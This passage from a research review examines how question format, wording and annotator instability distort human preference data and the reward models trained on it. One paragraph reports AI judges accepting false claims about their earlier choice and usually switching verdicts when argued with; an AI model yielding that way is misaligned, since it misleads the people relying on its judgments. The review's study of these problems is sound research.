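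Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and had it predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, trained on answers from different days, made the same choice for an average of 79.6% of pairs. A developer who surveyed that person on a different day could therefore end up with a system that gave the kidney to a different patient in about one in five pairs.

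However, much of that disagreement comes from the small amount of data. When Boerstler and colleagues replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. They took the rest of the disagreement as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But participants' occasional mistakes would also add to it, because the fixed rule made none.

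They were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73.4% of pairs. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people each learned from all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person on different days each learned from only one.

If the changes in people's answers are random, developers can reduce the problem by asking the same questions again and combining the answers. Boerstler and colleagues always asked participants to choose between two patients, so their results can't show whether ratings would have ranked the patients differently. Their participants also had nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might answer more consistently or less consistently.

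### Moral cases judged alone and together

Being able to compare moral cases seems to affect people's judgments more systematically. For *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), Landy, Lemli and colleagues wrote six pairs of stories in which someone kills one person to save others. In one version the killing is indirect and saves five people, and in the other it is direct and brutal but saves 100. They asked 305 people to rate how morally right or wrong the killings were. People who saw only one version of each story gave the indirect killing a higher average rating than the direct one (1.32 compared with 0.13), while people who saw both rated them almost equally (0.50 and 0.59).

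The stories and the scale stayed the same, so being able to compare the stories must have caused the shift. As with the dinnerware, comparison mostly removed a preference instead of creating a strong opposite one. The evaluability hypothesis offers an explanation, since brutality is probably easier to judge from one story than the number of lives is. The later journal article, *Moral preference reversals* (2024), reports that the ranking also reversed when the same people judged the stories both separately and side by side.

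In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) used two versions of the trolley problem. In the divert case, the participant can flip a switch that diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers towards one. In the drop case, the switch opens a trapdoor that drops a man in front of the boxcar, killing him but saving five others. The 300 participants saw either one case alone or both happening at once with time to flip only one switch.

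| What people saw | Divert | Drop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert case alone | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Drop case alone | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both cases at once | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

Diverting was more popular than dropping when people saw one case, but less popular when they saw both. Part of this reversal would happen even if nobody's judgment changed, because someone willing to flip either switch has good reason to pick the one that saves five people.

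The figures still don't fit a stable ranking. If 75.5% would divert and only 41% would drop, at least 34.5% would divert but not drop. With a stable ranking, those people would also divert when they see both cases, but only 18.1% of participants did. In a second experiment, the same calculation gives at least 46%, but only 23% diverted. The groups were small, so chance could explain some of the shortfall, but it appeared in both experiments. Seeing the drop case seems to have made diverting less acceptable.

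Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparison pushes people towards principles they can put into words. Diverting but not dropping makes sense if harming someone as a side effect is permissible and using him as a means is not, but few people can explain that distinction. It is much easier to say that one should save the most lives, or that one should never cause harm. In the second experiment, 62 people chose to do nothing. When the researchers asked them to choose again, 37 picked dropping and 20 picked diverting.

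In a third experiment, participants judged how moral each action was rather than deciding what to do. People who saw one case rated diverting at 6.04 out of 10 and dropping at 5.00. People who saw both answered on a scale from −5 to 5, and on average favored dropping by 0.45 points. This is closer to a true reversal, since doing nothing was no longer an option, although the two groups also used different scales.

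Similar reversals occur when people donate to charity. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, described two charities to 94 people. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The second spent less on administration but saved fewer than half as many lives. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 if it was the first and $254 if it was the second. People who saw both, and could give up to $500 in total, assigned $310 to the first and $102 to the second. The shared budget could have widened the gap between donations, but it doesn't explain why the order changed.

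In a follow-up with 201 people, Caviola and colleagues varied overheads and lives saved separately. Among people who saw only one charity, with overheads of 5%, those whose charity saved five lives per $1,000 gave an average of $284 and those whose charity saved two gave $316, a difference small enough to be chance. People who saw these two charities side by side gave $358 to the one that saved five lives and $60 to the other. But when the more effective charity's overheads were 90% instead of 5%, it received only $241 in the side-by-side comparison, although it saved just as many lives. Caviola and colleagues inferred that people also value low overheads for their own sake. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with human and animal charities and again found that people based their donations on effectiveness when they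 could compare charities.

### Choosing, rating and matching

Few studies have compared moral ratings with moral choices while showing people both options each time. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) did so with nine pairs of programs for treating a fictional cancer. One program in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared them a painful symptom. Some people chose the program that was more ethical to fund, some rated both, and some filled in a missing survival rate (a matching task).

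Lemli and Landy analyzed answers from 149 people. Participants favored the program that saved more patients 57% of the time when choosing, 62% when rating and 85% when matching. The difference between choosing and rating could easily be due to chance, and the data make a large difference unlikely. But these figures exclude ties, which only the raters could easily express. Different people did the choosing and the rating, so the similar averages don't show that any one person would give the same answer both ways.

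Landy and colleagues had found the same pattern with killings. In one study, 134 students attended two sessions about two weeks apart, matching in one and either choosing or rating in the other. They favored the killing that saved more lives 54% of the time when choosing, 52% when rating and 86% when matching. Scale compatibility would explain why matching differs, since people answer with a number of lives. Asking for a number had a similar effect even when there was no second killing to compare. People who were asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50 said yes in an average of 4.0 out of six stories. Others named the smallest number of lives that would justify the killing, and their answers implied a yes to the same question in an average of 5.6 stories.

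Moral ratings and choices can disagree even when people can see both options, although these studies might suggest otherwise. In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) asked how severely people deserve punishment for negligence. Each pair of stories varied how negligent someone had been, such as how much a driver had drunk, and how bad the result was, such as a damaged car or two deaths. Choices depended mainly on the result, while ratings depended more on the degree of negligence. Neither hypothesis the researchers tested predicted this, since both treated choosing and rating as similar tasks. A model trained on the choices could learn to punish a slightly drunk driver who killed someone more than a very drunk one who dented a car, and a model trained on the ratings could learn the opposite.

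## How stable annotators' judgments of AI answers are

Suppose annotators rate AI answers and also choose between them, and the two methods give opposite orders for 23% of pairs. Whether this is evidence against procedure invariance depends on how often annotators contradict themselves under each method alone. Suppose repeating the choices would reverse 20% of them, and repeating the ratings would reverse the order of 25% of pairs. If errors are independent and equally common on every pair, annotators go against their usual answer about 11% of the time when choosing and 15% when rating. These errors alone would make the two methods conflict on about 23% of pairs, even if nobody's preferences changed.

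Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable people's judgments are when they choose which patient should get a kidney. There is less evidence about judgments of AI answers, because developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same answer twice.

### Ratings of identical and similar items

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two public datasets to find cases where one person rated nearly the same thing more than once. The first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They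 were rating requests to a chatbot, not its answers.

To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that converts text into numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

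Both rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers, so in the rest people may have noticed a real difference. An appendix to the paper gives a different count for PRISM, with 43,933 pairs above the same threshold and 55% of them inconsistent, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. In that count, the rate is almost the same for loosely similar pairs as for exact matches. This would make sense if many of the pairs were different answers to a single prompt, because PRISM participants saw up to four such answers at once and were meant to score them differently.

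The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of those seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the person agreed with them and rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's appendix classes as the correct response.

The clearest evidence of instability comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether people can bury a geocache. These cases can't show how common such swings are, because the set includes only cases with scores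 at least 15 points apart.

The answers shown beside the greeting may also have changed between ratings. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the greeting would have appeared beside greetings from other models, and it could have looked dull next to one and perfectly good next to another. From the second turn on, participants rated two answers from a single model. If these were short and formulaic, they could be identical, so some of the repeated ratings may have come from the same screen. Someone asked to score two identical answers might give them different scores only because the task seems to call for it.

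### Non-attitudes

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotations are non-attitudes too, since an annotator has to put the slider somewhere even if she has no preference about how a chatbot greets people.

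They sorted the 44 cases into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the ratings | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | 36.5 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | 33.1 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
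| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is not yet firm | 1 | 22.0 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

Each type calls for different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix whatever caused the artifacts. They would keep genuine preferences, including unsettled ones.

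The ratings do little to support this classification. The two scores a person gave the same answer differ by about the same amount, on average, for non-attitudes and constructed preferences. The researchers told these types apart mainly by asking whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 exchanges that they coded as generic, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and cite this as evidence that the types are meaningfully different. But they had already treated generic content as typical of non-attitudes, so the result largely follows from their own criteria. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They found only one genuine preference, but this is little evidence of how common genuine preferences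 are, because the analysis excluded people who gave the same answer the same score twice.

A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. That is good reason to doubt that a few careless people cause them all, but it doesn't rule out brief lapses, because someone who reads a political answer carefully may still rush through a greeting. A reward model learns nothing useful from the inconsistencies, whether they come from inattention or from having no view. The developer still needs to know the cause, because better pay or shorter sessions might fix inattention but wouldn't help an annotator who has no view.

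### Wording and harm ratings

The researchers judged three of the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms to be the same request in different words, or at least equally harmless.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Ratings within 15 points | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
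| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

For the app, many people rated the two prompts very differently, but the differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out. That looks like noise, which averaging over more people would remove. For the reactor, the average rating fell by 15 points from one version to the other, and one person's rating fell from 100 to 0. Adding annotators would not remove that kind of difference.

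It is less certain that the wording alone caused this. One version asked how to raise a reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher judged them equivalent, but maximising power sounds more like a legitimate engineering goal, even if suppressing the shutdown system does not. The individual differences are even harder to interpret, because some people would probably have changed their ratings even if they had seen the same wording twice.

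The executives' education was a clear case, and people rated it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, and the kidney study likewise found more stable answers for obvious pairs than for divisive ones. Instability is therefore more of a problem for controversial or borderline questions than for most of what people ask a chatbot. PluriHarms exaggerates the instability because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts.

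### Whether consistent annotators are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings on average. When they split the annotators at the median for consistency, the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency only added random error, average ratings should have been about the same regardless of consistency.

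Here the researchers measured inconsistency by how widely each annotator's ratings varied across all the prompts on a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than by how differently she rated similar prompts. They divided this variation by the variation in random groups of her ratings, so that people who use the whole scale would not look less consistent than people who stay near the middle. However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. If an annotator gives 5 to a question about helping a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for methods, she is distinguishing between them, yet this measure counts the difference as inconsistency. The 13-point gap shows that people with a certain pattern of ratings are stricter, but it is much weaker evidence that unstable judgments make people lenient.

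The gap still matters if developers filter their data, because removing annotators who seem inconsistent would also remove many of the lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on labels by repeatedly drawing groups of five annotators and labelling a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

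This figure may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) flipped when the groups came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 labels, or almost 19%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons, although only the first filters out inconsistent annotators. Some borderline labels would also flip if a developer discarded half of the annotators at random, and the paper does not compare its result with this baseline.

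Another reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that better noise models can handle these problems. A reward model can estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each item is, and give less weight to judgments that carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but object that they would treat the four types as amounts of a single kind of noise, and that the errors lean towards leniency. The second objection rests on the 13-point gap, and a model could correct for leniency by also estimating how strict each annotator is. The first objection is stronger, because whether an annotator had a preference at all can't be inferred from a single rating.

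Repeating some questions would help show how stable annotators' judgments are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of items again, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

### Swapped choices

People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

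In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty online participants each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

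The rate of missed swaps is not an error rate for training labels, because each swap came after the participant had made her choice, and a real annotation platform would have recorded that choice correctly. Missing a swap also doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary. The participant may have had a good reason but forgotten which answer it applied to, or she may have trusted the website more than her memory. She couldn't check because the page showed only one answer.

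The written explanations suggest that many participants retained something of their original choice. In 35% of the swaps, the reasons they gave matched the answer they had picked, not the one on the screen. In 21%, the reasons matched the answer on the screen. One participant, for example, praised its clear list of steps, although the answer she had chosen contained no list. In another 36%, the reasons were too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the percentages are approximate.

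The experiment gives developers a reason not to rely on written explanations to check their labels, since people can write a plausible defence of an answer they rejected a moment earlier. It also suggests that many of the preferences were too weak for the opposite answer to look obviously wrong. Only asking annotators to judge the same pairs again later could show whether their first choices reflected stable preferences, and Wu leaves this to future work.

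Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models still had their original choice and reasons in the conversation. When Wu asked them to choose without giving reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose most, from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models continued to correct the claim almost every time.

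Disagreement had a much larger effect than misinformation. When the message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. In training, an AI judge usually scores answers without anyone arguing back, but this effect would matter if people discussed verdicts with the judge. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

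### Training on reversed labels

Unreliable labels might do little harm if a reward model can average them out. To test this, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Wu then used unaltered comparisons to measure each model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose, and its reward margin, which is how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one on average.

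Wu halved the smaller model's margin by swapping 16% of the labels, and the larger model's by swapping 33%. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 2.5 points with 20%. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the fall in the margin.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the short basil answer, which gives a reward gap of 0.85. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, the short answer is preferred in 58% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the best-fitting gap falls to 0.32. With enough data, random swapping doesn't change the order of the two answers as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, and accuracy depends only on the order. A smaller margin is therefore partly what a reward model should learn from less reliable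 labels. If every gap shrank in the same proportion, the developer could compensate by reducing τ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

But the swaps also changed how the smaller model ranked answers. With 10% of labels swapped, it ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, it ordered 20% differently. Its accuracy with the original labels was only about 17 points above chance, so the 4.5 points it lost with 30% swapped were about a quarter of that margin.

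To check whether this affects the answers users would see, Wu used best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half the labels swapped there was no improvement, as expected, because those labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. Yet the corrupted models' own scores for the picks kept rising as n grew.

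Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since people are probably least reliable when two answers are close. Wu also swapped the labels of only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. However, Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which is harsher than the effect of indecision. An annotator who can't decide between two answers would still pick the usual favorite about half the time.

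### Changing the question to suit the formula

Developers could accept that the way they ask affects the answers, and try to ask in ways that produce more usable data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested ways of getting people's answers to fit the assumptions behind a given training formula.

Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery van on a grid. They first learned the game's scoring: a move normally subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The researchers therefore knew the true reward, which nobody knows for a chatbot's answers.

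One common formula assumes that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another assumes they prefer the route that reflects better decisions, given how well the van could still do. Suppose two routes are each three moves long. The first collects two coins but ends 8 moves from the destination. The second collects no coins but ends 4 moves away. The first has earned more so far (−1 compared with −3), but the second can still finish with a higher total (43 compared with 41). If people choose the second route but the algorithm assumes the first formula, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what they value.

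The researchers tried to influence people's choices in three ways: showing them the relevant totals, training them to apply one of the formulas, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched each formula, first in the comparison group and then in the group they tried to influence.

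| Method | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the totals | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people in the formula | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training them, then switching to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Asking about immediate outcomes clearly changed people's answers, even though the routes and scoring stayed the same. So wording matters, but this isn't a failure of procedure invariance, because the two alternative questions are about different things. The neutral question could mean either, and most people seem to have read it as being about decisions. In the training experiment, the researchers went further and asked one group which path had the highest score so far, which is an arithmetic question.

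The samples were also small. Apart from the experiment that displayed the totals, each group had nine or ten people, and the significance tests treat their hundreds of choices as independent. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the experiment with different questions for misunderstanding the game or preferring a route that ended in the worst possible outcome.

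This remedy had some success. In most of the experiments, reward models trained on the influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those trained on the comparison group's choices. But choices that fit the formula better are not necessarily closer to what people want. Participants who learned to prefer the route with more points so far rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who learned the rule about decisions. The researchers could check their results against the game's true reward, but a developer training a chatbot would have no such check and might end up with consistent data that the annotators only half agreed with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the choice between these two formulas matters less for single chatbot answers than for tasks with many steps.

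Influencing annotators by giving them accurate information is easier to defend. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car, then asked them to compare pairs of clips, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. People who had seen the car crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

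If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that people's preferences are unstable. They had good reason to change their answers, because fast driving is a worse example for a clumsy car to copy than for a skilled one. Dandekar and colleagues consider it legitimate to influence answers with a video that is representative of how the car actually drives, but manipulative if someone picked the video to steer the answers. By that standard, showing annotators the best total that a route can still reach is fair, because it is true and hard to work out. Telling them that the route with more points so far is always better is manipulative, because it gives them the answer the developer wants.

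## Models trained on ratings, comparisons and user clicks

Researchers can test whether the form of feedback changes what a chatbot learns by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same answers, training a model on each, and checking whether the models differ. Bansal, Dang and Grover did this in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, both of which are now old and weak.

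### Disagreement between ratings and comparisons

Alpaca generated five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, and people judged 500 pairs of these answers. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, while thirteen others compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four people judged each item, and Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 counted as better than an answer rated 4.

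The two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs both ways, and its results differed for 58%. The table breaks down the human judgments.

| | Compared: equal | Compared: response 1 better | Compared: response 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

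Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so many pairs ended up with the same score. Giving two answers a 6 and then preferring one of them is not a contradiction. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those in which both picked a winner. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding figures were 8.9% and 38%.

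Disagreement in a third of cases is still a lot, since coin flips would disagree half the time. But people who used the same method also disagreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the combined comparisons of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in the table have 63.1% agreement (40.6% full agreement plus half of 45%). On this measure, switching from comparisons to ratings made no more difference than switching from one person to another.

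The two scores are not fully equivalent, because three people's combined judgment should be more reliable than one person's. If the method made no difference, two combined judgments should match more than 62.7% of the time, but the study did not measure how much more. Random error could explain all the opposite winners if each combined judgment went against the usual answer 22% of the time, which is a plausible rate for a single person. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's verdicts on complex tasks were inconsistent for 33% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. An error rate of about 21% would produce that result. Combining three people's judgments should reduce the error rate, though by less when the answers are close.

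In the gambling experiments, reversals mostly went one way. The table can't show such a pattern, because "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels. If people always chose the shorter answer but rated the longer one higher, the shorter answer would still be response 1 in about half the pairs, so the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. To find a systematic effect, researchers would have to sort the answers by some feature and check whether reversals mostly go one way. Bansal and colleagues found that length had little to do with either kind of judgment. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings.

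Some annotators also explained their judgments. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling", with a long list of rules. Raters gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, one of them because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". Perhaps people check an answer against the instructions when they see it alone, but notice which answer is livelier when they see two. The paper's summary describes a different pattern, in which raters reward dense answers and people who compare answers prefer accurate ones. A few examples can't show which is right, or whether there is any general pattern.

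The size of the gap between ratings is more informative, and it fits random error. The ratings were 1.58 points apart on average when they gave the same winner as the comparison, and 1.28 points apart when they gave the opposite winner. People are more likely to make mistakes about close pairs, although a real effect of the method would also change the winner more easily in close pairs.

Another test kept the 1 to 7 scale but showed annotators both answers at once. For 58% of 500 pairs, the order of the two answers differed from their order when rated separately. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they can compare answers. That would fit the evaluability hypothesis, but two sets of separate ratings might also differ on about half the pairs, because there are many ties and people's ratings vary a lot.

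### Reward models trained on each kind of feedback

Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgments for training, so they used 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5. They trained one reward model to predict the ratings and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train another on the comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of Alpaca's 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts.

Judges either compared each answer a model picked with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or rated the two answers separately. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the picked answer did better, with a tie counted as half a win. When judges compared answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When judges rated answers, the two models' picks had nearly equal win rates, 5.0 percentage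 points above a random answer's for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

A developer who judged answers by comparing them would conclude that comparisons make better training data, while one who judged by ratings would see almost no difference. This could happen because each reward model learns to favor whatever its own kind of feedback rewards. Suppose people give higher ratings to answers that follow every instruction but prefer lively answers when comparing. Given 64 answers, the model trained on ratings will pick the one that follows instructions most closely, and the model trained on comparisons will pick the liveliest. Each pick will then do better with judges who give the same kind of feedback its reward model was trained on.

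If ratings and comparisons were both noisy measurements of the same reward, one reward model might be better because its data was cleaner, but it should then come out ahead however people judged it. A noisier way of judging would shrink its lead without reversing it. The human results don't rule out noise as the explanation, because the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points under ratings, which could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues ran several more versions with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead in each, in percentage points.

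| Test | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| People judge, reward models built on Alpaca | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 judges, reward models built on RoBERTa, a smaller model | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, but with ratings converted to comparisons before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 judges, Alpaca retrained on the picks | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, each method favors the model trained on it. Both reward models in the third row used the same training formula, so the formula can't be the cause there. However, with 553 prompts, each difference has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The larger differences are around the edge of statistical significance, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance. The rows also aren't independent, because all the reward models learned from the same feedback, and the second and third rows share a comparison-trained model.

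The use of GPT-3.5 also makes the results harder to interpret. It was told to think step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its choice when comparing, so the two kinds of feedback differed in how much it reasoned as well as in the form of the answer. When GPT-3.5 also did the judging, a reward model may have gained an advantage by learning quirks of one set of instructions. Human judges avoid this problem, but the evidence of a reversal is weakest in the experiment that used them.

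The first three rows come from best-of-64, which changes the answer a user sees but not the chatbot itself. Only the last row involves chatbots that learned from the feedback. Bansal and colleagues retrained one copy of Alpaca on 5,000 answers picked by the ratings-trained model and another on 5,000 picked by the comparison-trained model. Both copies beat the original, but the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

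### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset allows a fairer comparison, because the same people rated and ranked the responses. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of people's preference for one response over another and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. As with Alpaca's answers, this doesn't mean that people preferred a response they had rated lower.

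Ratings and preferences may have agreed so much better here than in Bansal and colleagues' data partly because annotators could compare the responses while they rated them. Anyone who had just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 might have felt obliged to prefer the first. Wang and colleagues also cleaned the preferences heavily, keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropping the pair if even those were far apart. This raised the agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cleaning probably removed many careless answers, but it could also have removed pairs on which people genuinely differed.

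Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the two kinds of judgment, starting each from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than Alpaca. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
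| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair with a "much better" response counts three times as much as a pair with a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, preferences did almost as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data doesn't matter much if training uses everything the annotators reported.

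That conclusion holds for the kind of accuracy RewardBench measures, but it is weaker evidence about values. Many of the benchmark's prompts have a clear answer, such as correct code over incorrect code. Any conflict between ratings and preferences is more likely when both responses are acceptable and people disagree about what makes one better. Two reward models that score 93.0 and 92.7 could also disagree on up to 14% of pairs if they make entirely different mistakes.

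Scores on RewardBench can also depend heavily on who judged the responses. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork, whose training data apparently included judgments by GPT-4. On a difficult part of the benchmark, Skywork led by at most 2.2 points where people had decided which response was better, but by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had. Skywork seems to have had an advantage when GPT-4 was the judge, much as each reward model in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did best under the method that produced its training data.

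### Newer comparisons with images

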